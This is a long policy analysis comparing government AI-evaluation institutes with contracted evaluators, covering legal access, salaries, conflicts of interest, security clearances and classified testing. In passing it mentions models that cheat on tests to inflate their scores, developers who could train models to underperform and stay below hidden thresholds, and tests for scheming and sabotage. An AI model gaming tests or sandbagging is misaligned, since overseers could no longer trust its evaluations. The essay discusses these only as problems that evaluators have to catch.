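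The EU has legal power to evaluate AI models, whereas a British or American contractor can get access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether its developer is following the rules if the developer's answers to information requests aren't enough. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf.

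The European Commission issued detailed rules in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators did, so the company can't use them to learn the test. The developer must not impose limits that seriously hamper the work. On paper, this is more than AISI or CAISI can demand, and the Commission can extend it to outside evaluators.

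The European Commission can choose these experts in three ways. It can select them from applicants to a public call and keep a standing list of them, which would save time when a worrying model appears. It can directly appoint members of its scientific panel, a group of outside specialists it pays for the tasks they do, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws. Or it can use an ordinary procurement procedure.

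Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider its own earlier appointments of the expert. None of these automatically rules an expert out, which matters because there are few good evaluators and many have worked with developers. SecureBio (2026) calls its EU work its second major government contract for biological tests, after one from CAISI. The outside assessments of GPT-5 also included SecureBio's virology test.

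A developer can object to the choice of expert, but the expert is dismissed only if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the legal criteria, and even then the Commission may keep the expert. That gives the developer much less control than OpenAI reportedly has over its own embedded assessments, where in many cases it approves the individual visitors. Experts must keep the developer's secrets and follow the EU's rule on professional secrecy, so the Commission will probably decide what the public sees. These rules are only a few months old, so it's too early to know how they work when a developer resists.

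### American partnerships without a stated fee

In February 2025 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale mainly supplies training data to AI developers. The institute and Scale would write the tests together, and Scale would run them for any developer that volunteered. Developers could choose whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad.

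Neither Scale AI nor FedScoop mentions a fee, so it's unclear whether the government, the developers or Scale would pay. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing facilities that still couldn't keep up with demand. It had a commercial interest in saying so, but the point about demand is fair, particularly for smaller developers that CAISI had no time to test.

The weakness of this arrangement was that developers controlled whether the institute saw their results. A company with an alarming score had the least reason to share it, so the scores the institute received could have made models look safer than they were. The planned test subjects, which might include mathematics, reasoning and coding, were also less serious than the weapons and hacking risks that CAISI now focuses on. The arrangement could have helped developers compare their models and given officials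 some useful data, but it would not have reliably warned officials of dangers.

In June 2025 Meta, which builds its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion. Scale's interim chief executive said in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta would get no preferential access. Scale also promised that directors with a conflict of interest would step aside from the matter concerned. Meta's rivals still had reason to worry about showing Scale their unreleased models. That month Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale, though OpenAI said it had started doing so before Meta announced its investment.

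It's unclear whether the agreement with CAISI is still in force, or whether any developer ever used it. The Meta deal didn't deter every government, since Scale AI (2025) announced a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's AI safety institute that October. The EU's rules let the Commission end an expert's appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, and they list shared ownership as one factor to consider. A government could easily prepare for this kind of problem by putting a similar clause in any testing contract.

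In a newer partnership, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Edwards doesn't mention who pays. If the methods work, an evaluator might be able to test a model without seeing the developer's secrets or showing the developer its questions. That would remove one of the main reasons for keeping sensitive tests inside government, but the partnership is so far a research project.

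### Who ends up with the result

The arrangements differ most in what happens after the test.

| Arrangement | Who writes the test | Who runs it | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's second contract | Deloitte, under AISI's guidance | AISI, with Deloitte's help | Terms not public |
| Pattern Labs' second contract | Pattern Labs, after agreeing the scope with AISI | Pattern Labs | Work goes to AISI; publication terms not public |
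| AISI's bounty | Applicants | AISI | AISI |
| EU risk contracts | Contractors and the AI Office | The AI Office, or contractors on request | The Commission, which keeps the new tests private |
| EU expert appointments | Not fixed in the rules | Independent experts | Mainly the Commission |
| Scale AI agreement | CAISI and Scale AI | Scale AI | The developer |

None of these arrangements clearly pays an outsider to test an unreleased model from start to finish and then publish the findings. The Rethink Priorities contract is described so loosely that it might allow this. The EU's expert appointments come closest to providing the necessary access, but their secrecy rules make independent publication unlikely. Contracts have worked well for getting tests written. Governments have hardly tried using them to find out whether a new model is dangerous, so the almost complete lack of a public record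 doesn't show that contracting fails at this.

Governments don't seem to have paid for a reserve team either. An outside evaluator could have covered for AISI during its nine-week pause only if it already had a secure testing environment and the developers' consent. The government would have to pay the evaluator to stay ready, even in months when it wasn't needed.

A cheaper experiment would be to give AISI and a contractor the same model, access and deadline, and compare what they find. If the contractor missed serious problems that AISI caught, that would be strong evidence for in-house testing. No government appears to have published such a comparison.

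## Can a public institute hire and keep the experts it needs?

Whether civil servants would find more than a contractor when testing a model depends largely on who will take a government job. Anyone who can get the most out of a leading AI model could also work for a company that builds one, often for more than twice the government salary.

### What the jobs pay

AISI's job advert *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026, offered most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 a year to attack developers' safeguards and report what they found. Its five pay levels ran from junior to principal researcher, and the top three, which probably include most senior evaluators, started at £105,000.

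CAISI uses NIST's pay bands. In San Francisco, where CAISI has one of its two offices, the two highest bands for scientists run from $133,060 to $197,200, according to NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026). A February job advert, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), lists the same maximum and a minimum of $121,785. The maximum is the bigger problem, because the top band starts at $184,950 and a researcher who reaches it can gain at most another $12,250, however much they improve.

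METR has advertised research jobs at $250,000 to $450,000, with "much higher" pay possible for exceptional people. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs.

OpenAI and Anthropic hire people for very similar work. In mid-2026, OpenAI offered $380,000 to $500,000 for a researcher on cybersecurity risks. A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026) offered $310,000 to $460,000 for a job on the team that prepares for dangerous capabilities. Shibu (2025) reported in *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000* that the head of that team could expect that amount. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* offers $320,000 to $850,000 for work on highly autonomous systems.

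| Employer and job | Advertised yearly pay | Main items left out |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, top three levels | £105,000–£145,000 (about $142,000–$196,000) | Employer pension contribution of about £18,000–£22,000 |
| CAISI, top two bands, San Francisco | $133,060–$197,200 | Federal benefits |
| METR, researcher | $250,000–$450,000 | Retirement contributions of up to 8% of salary |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity risk researcher | $380,000–$500,000 | Equity and possible bonus |
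| Anthropic, red team engineer | $320,000–$850,000 | Any equity or bonus |

The conversion rate is $1.35 to the pound. The table probably exaggerates AISI's disadvantage, because the developers' figures are for San Francisco and salaries in London tend to be lower. The comparison is fair for CAISI, whose pay range runs from about a third to about half of OpenAI's lowest figure for the cybersecurity job.

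The real gap is wider because the table leaves out equity. OpenAI calls its equity "generous" but gives no figure in the adverts. Shares in a fast-growing company can be worth more than the salary, or much less if the company does badly. AISI's pension contribution offsets only a little of this. AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary, but at the top level only £74,605 of the £145,000 is base salary, so the contribution is about £21,600.

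Contracting avoids a pay cap, since civil service pay scales don't limit what an outside evaluator pays its staff. But the government still faces the market price, because an evaluator that pays its researchers $350,000 each has to recover the money from clients or donors.

### How governments narrow the gap

Nearly half of AISI's top salary is a technical allowance added to ordinary civil service pay. AISI's *Careers* says staff can spend it however they like, so it works as normal salary. The red team job is also outside the government's pay framework for digital specialists. These exceptions let AISI pay unusually well for British public research. In August 2026 the Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, was offering senior research associates £57,000 to £58,482, less than AISI pays its most junior researchers.

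AISI can also hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. CAISI employs only US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. Many of the best AI researchers in the US come from abroad, so CAISI may lose as many good candidates to this rule as to its salaries.

CAISI's special hiring rules mainly let it hire faster. Under direct-hire authority, which an agency can use when it has a severe shortage of candidates, NIST doesn't have to rank applicants or give preference to military veterans. NIST also has its own pay-for-performance system, but salaries under it have the same $197,200 ceiling.

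IFP suggests that CAISI pay senior researchers more by using NIST's authority for senior scientific posts or the excepted service, which covers federal jobs outside the normal hiring rules. NIST's authority may not help much. FederalPay's *Executive & Senior Level Pay Tables* (2026) lists a maximum of $228,000 for senior executives, a comparable tier, and METR's pay range starts $22,000 above that.

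Money would be a problem even without the cap. Raising the salaries of 30 CAISI researchers from $197,200 to $350,000, the middle of METR's range, would cost nearly $4.6 million a year, almost a third of CAISI's $15 million for fiscal 2026. AISI could afford such a raise much more easily.

CAISI also uses fixed terms. It can extend an appointment for up to four years without advertising the job again, which may suit a researcher who wants a few years in government before returning to industry. But new staff may have to serve a one-year trial, and when it ends they lose their job unless someone certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. That's a serious drawback for someone leaving a well-paid job at a developer.

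Secondments avoid some of these limits because an outside employer lends the person to the government and may keep paying them. AISI takes secondees and consultants. CAISI can bring in people from universities and some nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, or borrow staff from other agencies. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI also seeks guest researchers and nonprofit partners. IFP considers temporary transfers a stopgap that couldn't staff even its limited version of CAISI. Secondees also take their experience with them when they leave. A secondee from a developer would still depend on that developer for a salary, so secondments work better with universities and other agencies.

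Some people will accept lower pay because they want to do the work. AISI promises recruits access to several developers' unreleased models, freedom from product pressure and chances to publish. Someone working at OpenAI would normally see only OpenAI's unreleased models. CAISI has similar access, but the administration has stopped it from publishing its assessments, which makes it less attractive to scientists who want their work to be known.

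In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving says he moved from Google DeepMind to government because he thought coordination on AI was important and under-resourced. He had also led a team at OpenAI. Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI*, he called the job his favourite so far and described how technical research there had shaped policy. He was also trying to recruit his own successor, which gave him a reason to sound enthusiastic, but he had given up a job at a leading developer to take the post.

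A sense of mission also draws people to outside evaluators. Josh Engels left DeepMind's safety team for METR in 2026 and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). METR can offer such people that mission without the large salary cut they would take at AISI or CAISI, though they still give up equity.

### Who has joined and who has left

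Both institutes have hired strong people. AISI's *About* says its technical staff come from industry, universities and nonprofits. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led model alignment work at OpenAI. But a small team, however good, has fewer people to cover for anyone who leaves.

The evidence on departures is mostly about well-known people. Irving, AISI's chief scientist, left in 2026 to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, but planned to continue as an adviser. AISI lists the machine learning professor Yarin Gal as a former research director. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and a former head of governance at OpenAI, became its vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*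 (2026).

Several of those who left AISI went to a new nonprofit. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from AISI's alignment team had joined people from the research group Timaeus to found Sequent, which works on ways to make very advanced AI safe. Irving is one of the founders. Sequent, since renamed Resolution, aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, so it could attract more people from AISI. A government could still draw on these researchers' skills by funding the new group, but AISI can no longer assign them to an urgent problem.

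Others do go to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. A few individual cases are weak evidence of turnover among the people who run tests each week, and neither institute seems to publish a figure. Losing the engineers who build AISI's practice networks could do more damage than losing a famous scientist, and outsiders might not notice for months.

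Pay isn't the only limit on hiring. On 30 September 2026, all six of CAISI's teams were "not hiring at this time". NIST doesn't give a reason, but CAISI's federal loan ran only until that date, so money may be the cause. AISI had no technical research vacancies in November, but it had been recruiting until the end of September, so this could be a gap between rounds.

### Why elicitation takes practice

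A test result depends on the tester as well as the model. IFP points out that evaluators need to experiment with a model's scaffolding to find the most the model can do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it merely guessed an answer or failed because the question was flawed.

People learn to test AI models mostly by doing it. A test setup that works well for one model may keep the next from showing its full abilities, so written instructions go out of date quickly. Developers also keep much of what they know about their models secret from competitors. A government can get some of that knowledge by hiring people who have worked at a developer, and more by testing many companies' models itself.

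On a long task, small mistakes in the setup can have a large effect. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in AISI's simulated corporate network, and a skilled team gets the model to complete each step 96% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model completes the whole attack about 27% of the time (0.96³²). Now suppose a weaker team uses a tool that cuts off long outputs, so the model sometimes misses a password it needs and its success rate per step falls to 90%. It then completes the whole attack about 3% of the time (0.90³²).

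In ten attempts, the skilled team has about a 96% chance of seeing the model complete at least one attack. The weaker team has only about a 30% chance, so it will probably report that the model can't complete the attack. These percentages are made up, and real steps aren't independent or equally difficult, but the example shows how a modest difference in skill can cause a team to miss a dangerous capability.

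A model that cheats can cause the opposite error, a score that is too high. Detecting the cheating requires reading transcripts carefully, which also takes practice.

### Why a buyer needs testers

A government that bought all its testing might receive only the weaker team's report. An official who had never run such a test would have trouble telling whether a poor result was due to the model or to the contractor's testing. A government scientist who tests models regularly could make the government an informed buyer by asking how many setups the contractor tried, reading some transcripts, and rerunning part of the work with a larger token budget.

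Outsourcing can erode an agency's in-house expertise, as it did at NASA. In 1996 the agency handed most daily work on the space shuttle to United Space Alliance, a joint venture between aerospace companies. After the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that years of job cuts and outsourcing had stripped NASA of hands-on knowledge it had used to oversee safety. During the flight, contractor engineers had assessed the impact of a piece of foam on the wing using a model tested only on far smaller debris. Shuttle managers accepted the conclusion that the damage didn't endanger the crew.

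The board blamed budget pressure, schedule pressure and NASA's own culture as well as outsourcing. The shuttle is an imperfect comparison because it flew for decades, while AI models change every few months. AISI grew so quickly in its first year that a government could perhaps rebuild a lost testing team in about a year, but developers would release several new models before the team was ready.

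A public institute can be an informed buyer of outside evaluations with fewer than a hundred testers of its own. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year including overheads, so a core team of ten, for illustration, would cost about $3.5 million a year. The team would need to run some tests itself, because people who only managed contracts would gradually lose the skill they were hired for. IFP's own plan relies much less on outsiders, setting aside only 10% of staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants.

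### Contractors lose people too

One argument for contracting is that outside evaluators have more freedom to pay well and so can attract better people. METR's salaries support this, but developers recruit from METR and Apollo as well as from governments, and a nonprofit can't give its staff shares. In 2024 METR advertised research engineering jobs from $180,000, compared with $250,000 for its more recent research post. The comparison is rough because the jobs differ, but evaluators appear to be paying more to compete.

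A small contractor might also lose its ability to run one kind of test if two people resign, and the government might not find out until the next report. A contract can name the people who must do the work and require the firm to report departures, though it can't force those people to stay. METR's higher pay should make it easier for it to keep staff than for CAISI, but it's hard to know how much easier without turnover figures.

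### Conflicts of interest

The people who know the most about a developer's models have often worked for that developer. AISI's advert for its red team lists former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind among a recruit's future colleagues, and Christiano's past work at OpenAI raises the same issue at CAISI. Such ties can also lead to an institute losing its leader, as when the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as CAISI's director.

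A tester who still owns OpenAI shares could lose money if an alarming result delays an OpenAI release, and could gain if a rival's model does badly. Even a tester without shares may find it awkward to criticise former colleagues.

The usual first step in managing conflicts of interest is disclosure. CAISI's technical staff must file a confidential financial report within 30 days of starting and every year after. Ethics officials can then identify a conflict, but the public can't check whether they dealt with it.

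Selling the shares, or divestment, removes the direct financial interest, but it can be expensive for the employee, who gives up any future growth and may owe tax. Shares in a private company can also be hard to sell quickly. A researcher who moves from a developer to an institute and divests gives up the old shares and receives no new ones. A higher salary would make up for some of that loss, but CAISI has little room to offer one.

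A recused employee keeps the shares but stays out of decisions that affect them. US criminal law generally bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, unless they get a waiver or an exemption applies. An institute could extend this rule to people who recently worked for a developer but no longer own its shares. But then a former Anthropic researcher couldn't help test Anthropic's models, where their knowledge would be most useful. AISI has about a hundred technical staff, so it can find a replacement more easily than CAISI, whose teams are small. One or two recusals could leave a CAISI team without its best person for the job.

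As a compromise, the institute could let people who have sold their shares in a company advise on elicitation, while colleagues without ties to that company run the test and write the conclusions. This would preserve some of the expertise, but it would take more staff time, and the institute would need enough skilled people without such ties.

Divestment and recusal from past employers don't address the conflict of interest created by a researcher's next job. A CAISI researcher on a fixed appointment may expect to apply to one of the companies they've been testing, and may not want to antagonize it. A waiting period before joining a developer would reduce that pressure, but would also make it harder to fill a job that already pays less than half as much. Permanent posts with room for raises would help more, which is another reason to lift NIST's salary ceiling.

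## Which tests need security clearances or classified information?

Some tests require evaluators who have a security clearance as well as the right skills. A clearance is official permission to handle classified information, which a government restricts because its release could harm national security. This requirement is a serious argument for in-house testing, but it applies to fewer tests than it first seems to, and people outside the civil service can also hold clearances.

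### How clearance works

In the US, people can apply for a security clearance only if a federal agency, or a company that already does classified work, sponsors them for a job that requires one. Investigators look into the person's finances, criminal record, drug use and foreign contacts, and officials then decide whether to trust them with Confidential, Secret or Top Secret material. Normally only US citizens qualify. A Top Secret clearance often takes many months, so starting the process when a new model arrives is too late.

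Britain's two main clearance levels for this kind of work are the Security Check and Developed Vetting. Vetting officials usually expect about five years of UK residence for a Security Check and about ten for Developed Vetting. A researcher who moves to London from abroad to join AISI may therefore wait years to see the most sensitive files.

A contractor's premises need approval too. American officials check who owns the company, clear its senior managers and inspect how it stores documents. Foreign owners may have to accept limits on their influence over the classified work. Computers need separate approval before they can hold classified information. This is a problem for AI testing because the largest models need a lot of specialised hardware, and an ordinary commercial data centre won't qualify.

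People with a security clearance can see classified information only if they need it for their work, a rule known as "need to know". One tester might read intelligence about a group's interest in a pathogen, while a colleague with the same clearance writes the test software and never sees that intelligence. The rule limits the harm that one careless or disloyal employee can do, but it may also prevent the person best placed to notice a mistake from seeing the part of the test that contains it.

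US law has separate rules for nuclear weapons information. Most American secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them under rules set by the president. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, or producing the material for them, is Restricted Data from the moment it exists until the government declassifies it. The Energy Department has its own clearances for this material, called Q and L.

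Lawyers call Restricted Data under the US Atomic Energy Act "born secret", and the law's wording doesn't clearly exempt information that a private person works out alone. In 1979 the government used the act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the courts never settled how far the law reaches. An AI model trained only on public text might in principle combine facts into something that counts as Restricted Data. An uncleared tester who pushes a model hard on weapon design therefore risks getting an answer that they may have no right to keep.

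### Where secrets enter a test

Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a hostile group wants to make a dangerous pathogen but is stuck at one stage. The agency would classify this information to protect its source. Testers who don't know about it could spend weeks checking whether a model helps with stages the group has already mastered.

Developers have this problem now. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had a limited understanding of who might build such weapons, what they could already do, and how a model's abilities would translate into real risk. It attributed this partly to "information access restrictions".

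The questions can also be secret, because a question about the exact stage that matters would hint at what the agency knows. The agency can avoid this by having uncleared biologists write questions about twenty stages and telling only a few cleared analysts which one matters. The analysts can then check the score for that stage without revealing anything secret to the writers.

Secrecy is harder to avoid when grading answers. Much of the biology is published in journals or known to working scientists, so a contractor's experts can grade most answers. But in nuclear weapons work, an expert who confirms that an answer is correct may reveal a secret, even if the model was only guessing.

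OpenAI ran into this limit when it tested its o1 model in 2024. OpenAI says the nuclear questions came from Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT. It concluded that o1 with its safeguards on couldn't meaningfully help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. But OpenAI had used no classified information or Restricted Data, so it couldn't properly assess some steps in building a weapon, and it said a comprehensive evaluation would need the Energy Department.

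A test score alone might reveal very little, but a finding that a particular model can get past the stage where a group is stuck would reveal what the agency knows about the group and which model the group should use.

Testing by people without security clearances works best while models are weak. A model that can't answer textbook questions about a weapon probably can't help with the secret parts, so a public test can be reassuring. Once a model answers all the textbook questions, testers need to know what obstacles remain to judge how much that matters. Anthropic found it harder than it would have liked to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached its next threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. I expect governments to need cleared testers more as models improve.

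Hacking is easier to test without classified information, because an evaluator can see whether the model got into the practice network. Evaluators need clearance mainly when the test uses software flaws that a government has kept secret, or copies a real defence system.

Test questions can also be private without being classified. The European Commission uses ordinary contracts to keep its new tests from developers. In July NIST launched a testbed that uses data withheld from the people whose models it tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Some unclassified material is still too risky to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* promises to release its work only after careful expert review.

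### Classified testing in practice

The best-documented example of classified testing comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the US nuclear arsenal. In April 2024 it began red teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Testing the model there let NNSA's experts use what they knew without sharing it with Anthropic's engineers.

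After a year of this, NNSA listed signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic staff read it, and they turned it into a classifier, a program that automatically labels conversations as worrying or harmless.

The two sides then had to check the classifier without NNSA revealing secrets or Anthropic handing over users' conversations, so they used artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic generated the prompts from NNSA's examples, and NNSA checked that the classifier's labels were right. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

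The classifier raised no false alarms in testing, but the test probably included too few harmless prompts to show how often it would raise them in use. Overall accuracy was 96.2%, and all the errors were missed weapons prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been about weapons (the 3.8% overall error rate divided by the 5.2% miss rate on weapons prompts). If there were 300 prompts, roughly 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true rate could be almost 4%, which would mean a lot of false alarms among ordinary users. On real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, though a further step that reviewed several conversations together corrected this. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was switched on.

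Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called Anthropic's promise security theatre. She argued that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. I think she underrates what a model might assemble from public sources, but her argument is a fair challenge to any claim that the classifier is keeping someone from building a bomb. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic published the classifier's scores but not the red team's findings.

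The partnership was also vulnerable to an unrelated dispute. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department began reviewing all its uses of the technology and contracts for it. It's unclear whether the nuclear testing continued.

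Elsewhere in the US government, CAISI connects AI developers with the agencies that hold classified information. The TRAINS Taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security, began in November 2024 with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Institutes of Health and ten national laboratories. CAISI's agreements with developers allow classified testing, but its own job is to lead unclassified evaluations, and NIST tells it to coordinate its evaluations with the intelligence agencies and the Defense and Energy departments. A classified test is therefore likely to depend on another agency's information and perhaps its facilities.

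Britain has a similar but closer link. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helped AISI repair its testing environment after July 2026, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became AISI. When AISI changed its name in 2025, the government said it would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm. These ties should let AISI ask about a threat without first arranging a contract and clearances. How often it does so isn't public, and its best-known hacking tests don't seem to have needed secret information.

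### The June order and the August framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered several departments to create, within 60 days, a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the leading role in this testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

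Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. TechTarget reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Based on the timings AISI has piloted, 30 days is enough for automated tests and a round of manual work, but probably not for full expert red teaming afterwards.

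The order is voluntary and cannot be used to create a licence or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. The order provides no new money. It could also lead to sensitive details about models being collected in federal systems, making those systems an attractive target for spies.

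The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework for this testing. It didn't release the document or disclose which measures it would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework isn't classified, but its benchmarks and thresholds are (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026).

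There are good reasons to hide the benchmarks. A developer that had seen them could train a model to score badly and stay below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry the NSA. The reasons for hiding the unclassified framework seem much weaker. Outsiders could judge the process from the framework's rules on how long the government keeps a model, who may use it and what happens after a bad result, without learning how to pass a test.

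### The bill and the claim behind it

The American AI Security Act would make review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and after substantial changes, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The review would cover serious cyber threats and assistance with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, which is broader than the June order.

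The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. An understaffed agency could therefore let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. The NSA's expertise is in codes and networks rather than biology, so it would need help from other agencies or contractors for much of this work.

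The bill has gone to two House committees. This Congress ends in early January, so the bill's sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in the next one.

On 17 November Gottheimer argued that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This is probably true of most small nonprofits and startups. An evaluator with a few dozen staff, some of them foreign citizens, can't take over a classified test within a month.

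Outsiders can do classified work, though. Private contractors run almost all of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which design and maintain American nuclear weapons. The government owns the sites, but the contractors employ most of the people who work there, and many of those employees hold the highest level of clearance. Los Alamos and Sandia each employ more than 10,000 people. Since contractors already design warheads, working for one doesn't by itself rule someone out from grading a model's answers about them.

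The weapons laboratories have already done some of this work. Anthropic says it built its nuclear classifier with them and NNSA. Researchers at all three laboratories also use OpenAI's models, including in a programme to reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*.

These laboratories are much less independent of government than METR or Apollo, however. A laboratory that works on government land, with government money, on a programme the government sets is separate from it mainly in the legal sense. Knowing about weapons also doesn't make someone good at elicitation, so a laboratory would still have to hire or train people for that.

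The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. It suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors to check the NSA's work. These centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their agreements with government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The check would use up part of a 30-day window, but I think a second opinion is worth a few days when the NSA's assessment is secret.

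### What clearance rules out and what it slows

Different tests need clearance at different points.

| Test | What may be classified | What uncleared testers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Help with nuclear weapons | Most of the expert marking, many questions, detailed results | Test textbook knowledge |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | The threat picture, some questions and results | Write, run and mark most questions |
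| Hacking | Undisclosed software flaws, copies of real defence systems | Build practice networks and run attacks on them |
| Scheming and sabotage | Usually very little | Nearly all of it, if the developer gives access |

An evaluator without a security clearance can't see Restricted Data, check the NSA's thresholds or choose tests based on raw intelligence. A contract can't waive the clearance requirement, so a government that wants outside evaluators to do this work has to clear them.

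For everything else, clearance is mostly a delay, and new government employees, including recruits at CAISI, face it too. An agency could sponsor half a dozen people at an outside evaluator long before it needed them and let them work in its own secure rooms, so the firm wouldn't have to build any. The agency would have to give them some classified work in the meantime, because officials don't grant clearances just in case they are needed later.

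Security clearances would also limit what an evaluator can publish. People with access to classified information sign lifelong agreements not to disclose it, and many have to submit related writing for government review. For an organisation like METR, whose value to the public comes largely from what it publishes, that could be a bigger obstacle than the wait for clearances. It could keep its cleared staff apart from the rest, but then the staff who write its public reports wouldn't know what their colleagues had found.

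Secrecy makes test results harder to verify and act on, even when the testers are excellent. Outside researchers can't read the method of a classified test, so they can't check whether a poor setup missed a dangerous ability. A developer that can't see the threshold will also struggle to challenge a result or fix the problem. In a June 2026 letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Republican senator Ted Budd argued that open findings help the whole research community. He was responding to reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing, and he asked the administration to let CAISI and the NSA work together and to publish what it could.

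Without exposing the secret parts of a test, a government could publish how many attempts the testers made, how large a token budget they used, whether the safeguards were on, and whether a second cleared team got the same answer. Outsiders could then spot a careless test, though they still couldn't tell whether careful testers had asked the right questions. Cleared reviewers could tell, but they need the government's permission to see the evidence and often to talk about it, and the government can withdraw either permission.

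## Which arrangement can test more models, faster, and at what cost?

Most tests of AI models don't require a security clearance, so a government can choose who runs them based largely on capacity and price. Both depend on how many models it wants to test, because a permanent team costs nearly as much in a quiet year as in a busy one.

### What goes into the price

Staff are usually the largest cost. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000 a year, which is about $7,800 a week assuming 45 working weeks. Expert question-writers and human baselines cost extra. Deloitte's £950,000 contract covered question-writers and baselines for chemistry and biology.

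Someone then has to check what the model did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts from its tests. The review found refusals and faulty tools, either of which can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI's transcripts are often dozens of pages long. Even at five minutes each, one person would need about 13 weeks to read that many, so evaluators use software to sort them and people to check what the software finds.

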